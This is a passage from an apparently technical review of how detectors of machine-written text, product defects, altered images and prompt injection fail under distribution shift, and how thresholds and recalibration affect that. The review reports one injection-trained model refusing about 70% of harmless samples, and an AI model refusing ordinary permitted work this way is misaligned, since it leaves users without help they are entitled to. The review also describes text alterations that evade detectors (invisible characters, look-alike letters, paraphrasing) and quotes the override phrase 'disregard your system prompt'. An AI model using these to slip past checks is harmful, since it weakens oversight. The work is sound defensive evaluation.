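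The extra training recovered 18.8 of the 21.0 points lost, leaving a drop of 2.2. The labelled essays came from a validation set that FAID supplies. Shen and colleagues describe this as a small amount of additional training, but they don't give the number of essays. The repair needed little labelled data if 50 essays were enough, but if it took 5,000, the developer more or less trained a new detector. It is therefore unclear whether 91.5% should count as R or T.

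When the essays also came from language models absent from the training data, accuracy fell by 26.0 points to 67.7%, and extra training recovered 20.5 of those points. New language models alone lowered accuracy by only about one point, so most of the loss came from the change in the kind of text. FAID's own detector, which looks up similar texts in a database, beat RoBERTa on the source data (95.6%) but did much worse on the essays (62.8%).

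### Three ways to use the labels

The value of R depends on what the labels may change. A developer has three main options:

- Reset the threshold. This can fix a threshold failure but not a ranking failure. If the goal is a particular FPR, only harmless examples are needed.
- Refit the last layer. The last layer of a neural network usually multiplies the features that the earlier layers computed by a set of weights and adds up the results. The larger version of RoBERTa has about 2,000 such weights in a two-class detector. New weights can change the ranking, provided that the features contain something useful.
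- Adapt the whole detector. This changes the features too, so the detector can pick up cues it previously ignored.

In the earlier example with two cues, no threshold would help the formatting detector on the new source. Refitting the last layer could move the weight from formatting to meaning and bring accuracy back to 96%, provided the network already computes a feature for meaning. Otherwise, only a change to the earlier layers would help.

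In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) asked Clef-flash, a model that answers typed questions about images, whether photographs of factory products showed a defect. The model ranked the photographs well, with an AUROC of 0.924, but at its default threshold it caught only 43.6% of the defective products. Resetting the threshold using thirty normal images raised this to 71.2%, at an FPR of 3.6%.

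The case for refitting only the last layer goes back to at least 2022, when Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson published *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They argued that networks trained on data with a misleading cue often also learn the useful features. Refitting the last layer on a small set where the cue no longer predicts the label can then be enough to make the network rely on those features.

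Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, found less overfitting than expected when adapting whole networks on a handful of examples, even though millions of weights could fit accidental patterns in them. They compared ways of adapting image classifiers on ten datasets, and adjusting all the weights did about as well as more elaborate methods. The choice of pretrained model mattered more than the method. But they measured average accuracy, which depends much less on extreme scores than a TPR at a 1% FPR does.

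Luo and colleagues also found that, with one labelled satellite photograph per class, the adapted classifier's accuracy ranged from under 50% to over 80% depending on which photographs they drew. A comparison based on one draw, or even three, can therefore rank two methods in the wrong order.

Few-shot studies can also understate how many labels they use. Many choose the learning rate and the length of training on a large labelled validation set from the target, which a developer with only ten labels wouldn't have. On the satellite photographs, nine settings gave accuracies from 42.5% to 71.0%, and the best learning rate for the main network varied by a factor of 25 between draws. Luo and colleagues avoid choosing a learning rate by combining the predictions from several, which gave 70.2% accuracy.

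### Machine-written text from unfamiliar sources

Shen and colleagues started with plain RoBERTa because developers had often compared their new detectors with an older classifier without retraining it. They trained and tested RoBERTa on four benchmarks: IntelLabs (peer reviews), MAGE (ten kinds of text and 27 language models), MIRAGE (five kinds of text and 17 language models) and FAID.

RoBERTa matched or beat most of the specialised detectors on data like its training data. At an FPR of 0.1%, it caught practically all the peer reviews written by GPT-4o, while Anchor, the benchmark's own detector, caught 63.5%. Anchor had used the training data only to set thresholds, so the comparison isn't quite equal. On MAGE, RoBERTa's average recall over the two classes was 89.2%, close to the 90.5% of a model that processes eight times as much text at once.

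Results were much worse when the training and test benchmarks differed. Each table cell gives AUROC, then TPR at 1% FPR.

| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IntelLabs | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
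| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |

Detectors trained on the other benchmarks were close to chance at ranking texts in MAGE. On FAID, the detector trained on MIRAGE had a much higher AUROC than the one trained on IntelLabs (0.920 against 0.785) but caught about an eighth as many machine-written texts. Training on several benchmarks together helped only in some cases. The best combination raised AUROC on MIRAGE from 0.828 to 0.868, but on FAID it reached 0.828, below the 0.920 from training on MIRAGE alone.

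Shen and colleagues looked for the cause by testing a milder shift. They trained the detector on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each kind. AUROC averaged 0.934. But the detector gave 3,019 of 5,000 human-written texts (60.4%) a score of at least 0.95, meaning near-certainty that a machine had written them. The paper's other figures imply that at least 96% of the machine-written texts also scored that high.

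An operator with a frozen threshold of 0.95 would therefore catch nearly all the machine-written text and accuse more than half of the human writers. AUROC stays high because the machine-written texts usually score even closer to 1. Much of the useful ranking falls between 0.95 and 1, where a new threshold can use it.

The 1% figures for this test already use such a threshold. Shen and colleagues set one for each kind of text, using up to 500 human-written texts from the test set, so that at most five of them scored above it. With these thresholds, the detector caught 58.8% of machine-written text on average. The thresholds were not frozen before the test, and an operator with only a few labels could not reliably reproduce the result.

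Moving the threshold further won't recover the remaining losses, because the machine-written texts that the detector still misses have scores too similar to those of human-written texts to be ranked correctly. The researchers used the target labels to find which score ranges best indicated machine-written text, and ranked the texts accordingly. This caught 57.7%, slightly less than the ordinary threshold did.

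### What ten labels per class added

To improve the ranking, Shen and colleagues adapted the detector with ten human-written and ten machine-written texts of the new kind. Ordinary training on 20 texts might do little, so they first used meta-learning to seek a starting point for the detector that a few examples could easily improve.

The preparation used only the nine source kinds of text. In each round, the program drew ten labelled texts per class from one kind, made three small updates to the detector, and measured the error on other texts of that kind. It then adjusted the detector's starting weights to reduce the error that remained after the updates. After 2,000 rounds, the researchers made three updates in the same way using the 20 target texts. The updates changed only small add-on modules and the last layer, about 0.7% of the model's weights.

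They also combined the adapted detector's score q with the original score p:

combined score = w × p + (1 − w) × q, where w = 2|p − 0.5|

The weight w is large when the original detector is confident, which it nearly always is. If p is 0.99, w is 0.98. The combined score is then 0.970 if the adapted detector rates the text as certainly human-written (q = 0) and 0.990 if it rates it as certainly machine-written (q = 1). The adapted detector therefore reorders texts that the original one scored almost equally, which can decide which of them are flagged at a 1% FPR.

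The table shows the TPR at a 1% FPR for five of the ten kinds of text, with the average over all ten.

| New kind of text | Original | Adapted | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News (XSum) | 27.4% | 44.8% | 42.0% |
| Stories from writing prompts | 55.2% | 73.8% | 83.2% |
| Scientific writing | 72.0% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 60.2% | 58.4% | 66.0% |
| Simple explanations (ELI5) | 66.2% | 48.4% | 63.6% |
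| Average of ten | 58.8% | 62.5% | 69.0% |

Adaptation alone raised the average by 3.7 points, but it lowered the TPR on three of the ten kinds of text. The combination beat the original on every kind except ELI5, although Shen and colleagues write that it improved on all ten. If S is the 80.1% that RoBERTa reached on MAGE's ordinary test, the drop is 21.3 points. Adaptation recovered about a sixth of that and the combination nearly half. This comparison is rough because the ordinary test uses one threshold for all ten kinds. Shen and colleagues chose the weighting formula because it did best on these results. Fixed mixtures of the two scores never got above 63.6%, so a large part of the gain depends on the choice of formula.

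The same method did less well on HC3, an early collection of answers by people and ChatGPT. The original detector, trained on MAGE, caught 89.6% of the ChatGPT answers at a 1% FPR. Adapting it with ten labels per class lowered this to 86.0%, mostly because of open-domain questions, where the TPR fell from 88.8% to 64.2%. The combination reached 92.1%.

More labels made no difference. With 5, 10, 20 and 50 labels per class, the adapted detector's average TPR on HC3 was 87.3%, 86.4%, 87.7% and 87.3%, though the paper's tables give slightly different averages for ten labels. Shen and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from the meta-learned starting point and not from the particular labels. That starting point depends only on source data and could be used without target labels, so if they are right, the gain isn't really from few-shot recalibration.

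The evidence for this is incomplete, though. Adaptation produced no gain on HC3, and the paper doesn't vary the number of labels on MAGE, where it did. Three small updates may also be too few for 100 labels to have more effect than ten. Testing the starting point with no target labels would show what it contributes alone, but the paper reports no results with fewer than five labels per class. If the TPR stayed the same when the updates were run with randomly shuffled labels, that would show the detector had learned nothing from the labels.

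### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Although a threshold is a single number, resetting it can take many labels because the right value depends on rare, high scores. Suppose an operator scores n harmless target examples and uses the highest score as the threshold. If there are no ties, the next harmless input is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the probability that it ranks highest and triggers a false alarm is 1/(n + 1).

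With ten examples, the expected FPR is therefore 1/11, or about 9%. With Lee's thirty normal images it would be 3.2%, close to the 3.6% that Lee measured. A lower threshold raises the FPR. If j of the n scores lie above a threshold set at the next score down, the expected FPR is (j + 1)/(n + 1). The detector in *PVDetector* may flag one of its 100 harmless queries, a rate of 1%, but the expected rate on new queries can be about 2%.

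*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to set thresholds for a detector of images slightly altered to fool a classifier. For an intended FPR of α, it sorts the n harmless scores from low to high and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. If that position is greater than n, the threshold is infinite and the detector flags nothing. At α = 1%, this happens with fewer than 99 examples.

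These are averages over many possible samples, and an operator has only one. A threshold set at the highest of n harmless scores gives a true FPR above p only if all n examples fall in the lowest 1 − p of harmless scores, which has probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 1%, an operator needs 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 299 examples. With 99 examples, the chance of exceeding 1% is 37%.

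| Intended FPR | Examples to meet it on average | Examples to meet it with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The extra confidence reduces detection. Setting the threshold at the highest of 299 scores gives an expected FPR of only 0.33%. At that rate, the detector in the earlier bell-curve example would catch about 35% of attacks instead of 50%. A larger sample lets the operator use a lower threshold with the same confidence.

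Yun and colleagues measured how much the FPR varies in practice. They drew random sets of harmless images, set a threshold for a 5% FPR on each set, and tested all the thresholds on the same 5,000 other images. The table compares the standard deviation of the FPR across 100 draws with the theoretical value, roughly √(α(1 − α)/n).

| Images per set | Average FPR | Measured spread | Spread in theory | FPR at the 95th percentile |
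| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 2.18 points | 8.32% |
| 250 | 5.04% | 1.17 points | 1.38 points | 7.04% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 0.97 points | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 0.69 points | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 0.44 points | 5.76% |

The measured spread closely matches the theory for small sets. For large sets it is too low, probably because all the sets came from the same pool of 5,000 images and so overlapped heavily. At an intended FPR of 1%, the formula gives a spread of 0.31 percentage points for 1,000 examples, nearly a third of the intended rate.

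Recalibration works only if the examples resemble the inputs the detector will later receive. Yun and colleagues applied five harmless changes to the images and compared the original threshold with one reset on images changed the same way. The target FPR was 5%.

| Change to the images | FPR, original threshold | FPR, reset threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
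| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

The reset brought the FPR close to 5% in every case. But Yun and colleagues don't report how many altered images the detector still caught. Lowering the FPR that far from 79% requires raising the threshold a long way, possibly above the scores of many attacks, as happened with ProtectAI-v2.

Even a large set of harmless examples can produce a bad threshold if the examples are too similar. In a related experiment, Yun and colleagues set each threshold using 5,000 images with only one kind of harmless change. A threshold based on noisy images flagged 65.6% of cropped images and 54.3% of mirrored ones. When the 5,000 images included all three changes, the FPR was between 4.3% and 5.6% for each. A chatbot operator who takes 299 harmless prompts from one customer or one afternoon could make the same mistake,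 and the confidence calculation wouldn't reveal it.

### Correcting features with two to eight images

A few harmless examples can also improve the ranking, if the method makes few enough changes. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the features of detectors that look for defects in photographs of factory products. A new batch may be photographed under different lighting or at a slightly different angle, and it may have no known defects yet. SPARC uses two to eight images from the new batch that someone has checked and found normal.

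The method works on one small patch of the image at a time. A pretrained network turns each patch into a list of features. At each position, SPARC computes the average over the k normal images and finds the directions in which those images differ from one another, of which there are at most k − 1. It treats these differences as effects of lighting or position and removes them from later images:

corrected feature = f − VVᵀ(f − μ)

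Here f is the patch's feature list, μ is the average, and the columns of V are the directions to remove. Suppose a patch has two features, and two normal images have the values (3, 1) and (5, 1). The average is (4, 1), and the images differ only in the first feature. Removing that direction sets the first feature to its average, so a later image with (6, 3) becomes (4, 3). A defect is then visible only if it changes the second feature.

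Most of the detectors compare new images with stored examples, so SPARC corrects the stored features in the same way. It doesn't train any weights or set a threshold. Han and colleagues tested it on seven detectors whose image scores depend on patch features. The table gives the average change in AUROC across the seven detectors, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | 2 images | 4 images | 8 images |
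| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MVTec AD 2 (new lighting) | +4.2 | +9.5 | +18.3 |
| AeBAD-S (changes in lighting, background and viewpoint) | +1.7 | +2.7 | +4.8 |
| VisA (no deliberate shift) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| RAD (no deliberate shift) | 0.0 | +0.2 | +1.4 |

Both the structure of the correction and the extra images matter. On the two benchmarks with a deliberate shift, Han and colleagues gave three of the detectors the same eight images but used them to match the overall statistics of the features. This raised AUROC by 1.8 points, compared with 12.9 for SPARC.

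However, most of the gain on MVTec AD 2 depends on an overlap between the calibration and test images. The benchmark can contain several photographs of the same scene under different lighting. In the main test, one photograph of a scene could be used for calibration and another for testing. When Han and colleagues removed every test photograph that shared a scene with the calibration images, the gains nearly disappeared.

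| Detector | Gain in the main test | Gain on new scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PatchCore | +14.8 | +0.6 |
| PaDiM | +21.7 | +2.0 |
| SPADE | +17.2 | +3.1 |
| AnomalyDINO | +10.3 | +0.7 |
| SubspaceAD | +14.9 | +5.4 |
| WinCLIP | +16.4 | −0.7 |
| MuSc | +33.1 | +0.3 |

The formula suggests why. SPARC removes every difference between the k calibration images, so after the correction they all have exactly the average features at every position. Another photograph of one of those scenes probably also ends up close to the average, so it looks very normal. A photograph of a new scene still differs from the average in directions that SPARC didn't remove. More calibration images also cover more of the scenes in the test set, which may explain part of the growth from two images to eight.

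In another control, Han and colleagues took the eight normal images from the original training data instead of the new batch. For the six detectors they tested this way, the average gain across the two benchmarks with a deliberate shift fell from 14.3 points to −0.3. They conclude that the correction captures something specific to the new batch. Given the results on new scenes, much of what it captures could be the individual scenes rather than the lighting they share.

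The person who checks the images may also miss a defect. Han and colleagues replaced some of the eight normal images with defective ones and remeasured the seven detectors' average gain on MVTec AD 2.

| Defective images among the eight | Change in AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | +18.3 |
| 1 | +15.0 |
| 2 | +11.4 |
| 3 | +5.6 |
| 4 | +1.7 |

With three defective images, all seven detectors did better than without the correction, but with four, two did worse. The detectors' average score on a separate measure, how well they located the defects, fell below its uncorrected level at three defective images. These tests used the main set-up, with its shared scenes, so they show how quickly errors in checking reduce the gain but not how much would remain on new scenes.

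A threshold can be much more sensitive to such labelling mistakes. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among n supposedly harmless examples, a single mislabelled attack may determine it, and the detector then misses every attack that scores lower.

SPARC's calibration images can't be used to set the threshold either. The correction gives them all the same features, so their scores no longer show how much normal images vary. Yun and colleagues avoid this kind of problem by fixing the whole scoring procedure before they score a separate set of harmless images for the threshold. A factory with 16 checked images could use eight for the correction and eight for the threshold, but setting the threshold at the highest of eight scores would still give an expected FPR of 11%.

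## Measuring errors on harmless inputs as well as on attacks

Many robustness tests alter only the attacks and measure how many the detector still catches. If the same alteration raises the detector's scores on both attacks and harmless inputs, these tests can show an improvement even though users would see many more false alarms.

### Changing one class or both

For detectors of machine-written text, the harmless class is human writing. An app that adds invisible characters to whatever people paste into it treats a student's own essay and a chatbot's essay alike. A one-sided test alters only the machine-written texts and compares them with clean human texts. A two-sided test alters both:

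one-sided: AUROC₁(a) = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

two-sided: AUROC₂(a) = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

H stands for the human texts, M for the machine-written ones, and S for the detector's scores. The subscript a marks the same texts after alteration a.

In the earlier bell-curve example, a rise of 1 in every score left the two-sided AUROC at 0.95 and raised the FPR from 1% to 9%. The one-sided AUROC would rise to 0.99, and a one-sided test would not measure the extra false alarms.

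### Nine detectors of machine-written text

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran both tests on nine detectors. They took 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written documents from each of two public corpora, RAID and DetectRL. They applied the same alterations to both classes, eleven on RAID and seven on DetectRL. They set the thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on half of the unaltered human-written documents and confirmed the rate on the other half.

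One of the nine detectors uses only the average log-likelihood, which measures how predictable the text is to a language model and tends to be higher for machine-written text. Inserting invisible zero-width characters raised this detector's AUROC from 0.752 to 0.996 in the one-sided test. In the two-sided test, the AUROC was 0.576, and the detector flagged 98% of the altered human documents. On DetectRL, it flagged all 1,440 altered human documents.

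The table gives some of the RAID results. Binoculars compares the predictions of two related language models, and the RoBERTa classifier was trained on labelled examples. The last two columns use the threshold set on clean human text.

| Detector and alteration | Clean AUROC | One-sided | Two-sided | Machine text caught, before and after | Altered human text flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
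| Log-likelihood, invisible characters | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 21%, 95% | 98% |
| Binoculars, invisible characters | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 74%, 80% | 62% |
| Binoculars, paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74%, 68% | 14% |
| Binoculars, synonyms | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 74%, 30% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, invisible characters | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 23%, 0% | 0% |

Across both corpora, the one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration, and 31 of those increases were significant. The two-sided AUROC fell significantly in 93 combinations and rose significantly in none.

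A detector that does better on clean text can do much worse on altered human text. Fast-DetectGPT works from a language model's predictions. Switching it from a small model to the larger pair its developers recommend raised its AUROC on clean RAID text from 0.828 to 0.854. With invisible characters added, the share of human documents it flagged went from 2% to 99.9%.

These results are for heavily altered texts, in which the invisible characters left no run of three original characters intact. An essay with one or two stray invisible characters may score quite differently, and most human texts will have none. If 1% of human documents had been altered this heavily, the log-likelihood detector's overall FPR would be about 2% (0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 98%), which is still double the intended rate. The extra false alarms would all affect people who had not deliberately done anything unusual.

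The more relevant test depends on who alters the text. Swapping about a fifth of the words for synonyms lowers the scores of both human and machine text, so Binoculars has a lower AUROC in the one-sided test (0.67) than in the two-sided test (0.80). Human authors have little reason to run their own work through a synonym tool, so the one-sided test is more realistic for this kind of change, and its 30% detection rate is the more relevant figure.

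### Why AUROC can rise while detection falls

Paraphrasing with DIPPER, a language model built for that purpose, raised the one-sided AUROC of five of the nine detectors on RAID, but all nine caught fewer machine-written texts at the fixed threshold. For Binoculars, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while the TPR fell from 74% to 68%.

Shill and Nandi explain that paraphrasing makes the scores of machine-written texts more uniform. The lowest scores rise, which improves the ranking, but some of the highest fall below the threshold. The figures for Binoculars are consistent with this. The machine-written texts it detects score higher than nearly all human texts, so the ones it misses must have scored higher than roughly 45% of human texts before paraphrasing and 80% after.

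On DetectRL, DIPPER instead raised the TPR of five detectors, including Binoculars (73% to 78%). But more human text crossed the threshold there too, and Binoculars flagged 8% of it after paraphrasing. DetectRL also alters texts by translating them into a second language and back. This raised the AUROC of RADAR, a trained classifier, from 0.921 to 0.956 in the one-sided test, but the two-sided AUROC was 0.554 and RADAR flagged 37% of the human documents.

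### When the alteration changes the label

If a language model paraphrases a human-written text, this arguably changes who wrote it, so a detector that flags the paraphrase may not be making an error. Adding an invisible character doesn't change who wrote the text, so flagging it is still an error.

Park and Kim (2026) ran into this problem in *Relational Over-Regularization* with a detector that measures how similarity varies from sentence to sentence. Its FPR was 1.57% in the standard test. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 paraphrased both the human and the machine-written texts, accuracy was still 90.59%, but the FPR was 88.24%. The detector missed 1.22% of the machine texts, which together with the other two figures implies that only about 9% of the test texts were human. A detector that flagged everything would therefore have been about as accurate. With equal numbers of human and machine texts,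 the accuracy of Park and Kim's detector would have been 55%.

Park and Kim attribute the false positives to the rewriting rather than the detector, because the language model leaves its own patterns in the human texts. A second graph-based detector had similar false-positive rates, which supports their explanation. But people do use language models to rewrite their own work, and the explanation doesn't help a writer whose essay is flagged.

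Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, measured how editing by a language model affects the results of Pangram 4, a commercial detector. Pangram flagged none of about 10,000 web pages from before ChatGPT. It flagged 54.6% of human essays after a language model had made minor corrections to them, and 94.3% after a full rewrite that kept the content. Pangram has a separate category for AI-assisted text, which the researchers merged into a two-way decision, so some of those flags may be accurate. Their own detector, which reads an outline of a text's ideas instead of its wording, flagged 0.5% of the same essays after minor corrections and 2.6% after the full rewrite.

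The rule a detector enforces therefore determines whether 54.6% is an error rate. If a university bans machine-written prose but allows grammar correction, most of those flags are false accusations, whereas they are correct if it bans all use of AI. Anyone running a two-sided test has to decide which rule applies before counting errors.

### What cleaning the input restores

Some alterations are easy to undo. Shill and Nandi removed zero-width characters, replaced look-alike letters (such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a"), and applied a standard Unicode normalisation before scoring. They did not change the thresholds.

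For invisible characters, this restored 97% of the documents exactly and returned every detector to its clean detection rate. The log-likelihood detector went from flagging 98.5% of human documents to flagging 1.0%. Look-alike letters were slightly harder, and detection on RAID returned to between 86% and 104% of its clean level. For texts with extra spaces, merging repeated spaces restored at least 90% of detection.

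The researchers' own table lists 47 look-alikes, while the full Unicode list has 1,861 that map to ordinary characters. Cleaning with the full list altered 15% of clean RAID documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and raised the FPR on clean human text for four of the nine detectors.

Cleaning can remove invisible characters, so a reported failure on them may be due more to missing preprocessing than to the detector. Readers therefore need to know whether the evaluators cleaned the text. Cleaning can't reverse a synonym swap, because nothing in the text marks which words are new. The researchers also tried paraphrasing every document before scoring it, hoping to remove any changes an evader had made. On unattacked text, this lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81, since the paraphrases mostly reflect the paraphrasing model.

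### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Unaltered harmless inputs can also be difficult to classify. A security trainer may ask a chatbot how prompt injection works, using the same words as an attacker. PIDS-Bench, by Shire and Kim, includes 1,472 harmless prompts of this kind, which discuss security, system prompts or model behaviour but contain no attempt to override anything. Of these, 872 come from three public collections of instructions and conversations, and the researchers wrote or curated the other 600 to be especially difficult.

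The hard harmless prompts are one of five fixed stress sets. The others cover disguised attacks, specialist subjects, changes of format, and an even mix of attack types. The three detectors that Shire and Kim trained caught 97% to 99% of the disguised attacks, but that set contains only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the detectors would flag harmless text with the same odd characters.

The table covers all seven detectors in the benchmark. The first three were trained on the benchmark's data, and the rest are released models at their default settings.

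| Detector | F1, ordinary test | FPR, external hard prompts | FPR, curated hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

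DeBERTa-v3 has the best F1 and flags only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, yet it flags nearly a third of the external hard ones. Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes the problem, because the two general safety filters flag fewer hard prompts overall. ProtectAI doesn't fit that account, because it is an injection detector and has the lowest false positive rate of the seven detectors on the external prompts.

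The researchers then tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained. No threshold gave any detector both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the external hard prompts. With F1 held at 0.95 or above, the lowest average FPR was 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the word-frequency detector and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32.1% of the hard harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9, which is as high as real attacks score, and 62.8% a score of at most 0.1. The ranking therefore fails between attacks and hard harmless prompts. Shire and Kim write that the problem isn't a ranking failure, but they are referring to the ordinary test, where the ranking is nearly perfect. Rescaling the scores halved the calibration error but left the FPR unchanged, because rescaling keeps the scores in the same order.

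A higher threshold can still reduce false alarms if the operator accepts more missed attacks. When the researchers used the hard prompts' own labels to choose a threshold for DistilBERT, they could lower its FPR on the whole hard set to 5%, but it then caught 78.9% of attacks.

Part of the problem is that detectors react to individual words. The word-frequency detector gave a score of 0.717 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. A simple list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the hard harmless prompts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found the same problem in language models trained to resist injections. One such model refused about 70% of 61 harmless samples, including documentation on how to "ignore" whitespace when comparing files.

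### Why more training examples fixed only the curated prompts

An obvious remedy is to include hard harmless prompts in the detector's training data. Shire and Kim added 419 curated examples, none of them in the test sets, and retrained the two neural detectors.

| FPR on hard harmless prompts | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa-v3, curated | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3, external | 31.4% | 31.0% |
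| DistilBERT, curated | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, external | 46.1% | 39.0% |

F1 on the ordinary test didn't change. The contrast probably arises because the new examples resemble the curated test prompts much more closely than they resemble the external prompts. In effect, the curated prompts became an in-distribution test, while the external prompts still came from an unseen source. Using 100, 200, 300 or all 419 examples made no consistent difference to the external FPR, so more examples of the same kind probably wouldn't help. None of the experiments added examples from the external collections.

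DeBERTa-v3 wrongly flagged 59.1% of the harmless external prompts that had an explicit instruction pattern, such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7% of the rest. The collection a prompt came from had a separate effect. The FPR was 37.0% on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which supplied no harmless training data. It was 18.3% for OpenAssistant and 4.7% for Dolly, which had both supplied some in paraphrased form. That ordering fits the unseen-source explanation, although the collections also differ in content.

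Extra training on attacks can also cause false alarms. When *Defusing Explosive Prompts* fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 on attacks hidden in longer documents, its recall on attacks inside Wikipedia text rose, but its FPR on harmless Wikipedia text also rose, from 0% to 47%. The FPR on every other kind of document stayed at or below 3%. The detector had apparently learned to associate Wikipedia's style with attacks, and averaging the FPR over all the documents would have made the problem look smaller.

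A very low FPR on one set of hard prompts is therefore weak evidence of a low FPR on others. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a new filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the prompts in NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with planted trigger words. Another filter, Granite, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. The two filters differ clearly on NotInject, but its prompts are constructed, like the curated ones in PIDS-Bench. The retrained DeBERTa-v3 flagged almost none of the curated prompts but 31% of the external ones.

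### Opposite errors under the same threshold

A detector applied to a new subject can miss attacks or raise false alarms, and the same detector can make different errors on different subjects. The PIDS-Bench set for specialist subjects pairs harmless texts with attacks written in the vocabulary of each field. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) reports a similar test of two detectors of machine-written text, BERT and RoBERTa, with thresholds fixed on the source data. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the TPR and the share of harmless inputs that the detector does not flag.

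| Detector | Target data | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT (injections) | Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 70.3% |
| DistilBERT (injections) | Legal text | 99.2% | 25.4% | 86.9% |
| BERT (machine-written text) | Peer reviews | 49.8% | 0.0% | 74.9% |
| BERT (machine-written text) | arXiv | 80.2% | 41.5% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa (machine-written text) | arXiv | 84.6% | 0.0% | 92.3% |
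| RoBERTa (machine-written text) | Wikipedia | 89.3% | 51.6% | 68.9% |

BERT has similar balanced accuracy on peer reviews and arXiv papers, but it misses half of the machine-written reviews and flags none of the human-written ones, while on arXiv it wrongly flags two in five human-written papers. Raising the threshold might help on arXiv, but it would cause BERT to miss more machine-written reviews. DistilBERT has the same conflict between legal text and code, although its false positive rate on legal text varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 19.8 points).

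Format changes mostly raised false alarms. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts from the hard set and wrapped them in a data format, embedded them in other text, or put an official-looking instruction in front. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 71.9% of the wrapped prompts, 79.6% of the embedded ones and 91.8% of those with an added instruction, compared with 38.3% of the unaltered hard set.

### Do stress tests exaggerate everyday false alarms?

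Most people never ask a chatbot about prompt injection, so an FPR of 31% on prompts about security could be irrelevant to most operators. Shire and Kim agree that their figures don't predict the FPR in everyday use, because they didn't measure how common such prompts are in any particular product. They treat the curated prompts as a worst case and the external ones as the more cautious guide. They chose the external prompts by topic, without looking at what any detector flagged. Attacks mislabelled as harmless could inflate the rates, but two annotators disagreed about that label on only one of 200 prompts.

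An operator can combine the two kinds of measurement. If a share q of harmless traffic resembles the external hard prompts, then:

overall FPR = q × (FPR on hard prompts) + (1 − q) × (FPR on ordinary prompts)

DeBERTa-v3's rates of 31.4% and 1.2% give an overall FPR of 1.5% if q is 1%, 4.3% if q is 10%, and 16.3% if q is 50%. The objection therefore holds for a recipe assistant but not for a help desk that serves programmers. Even the 1.2% rate on ordinary prompts may be too low, because those prompts are paraphrases written by a language model, and detectors have exceeded their intended FPR on real users' prompts.

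The overall figure also doesn't show who receives the false alarms. At a q of 1%, 10,000 harmless prompts produce about 154 false alarms, 31 of them on the 100 prompts about security. False alarms from detectors of machine-written text are also concentrated on certain kinds of writing. Park and Kim's detector flagged 25% of human-written news articles, and for two of the three newer language models they tested, its FPR on documents under 500 characters was between 64% and 71%. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) reports an FPR of 76.3% for a RoBERTa-based detector on formal human writing. Someone who writes formally for a living would face that rate even if the average across all writers were low.

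## Testing against an adversary who responds to the detector

Because attackers respond to the detector they face, a test set collected in advance does not contain the inputs they will use against it. An adaptive test addresses this by letting someone change the attacks after the developer has finished the detector.

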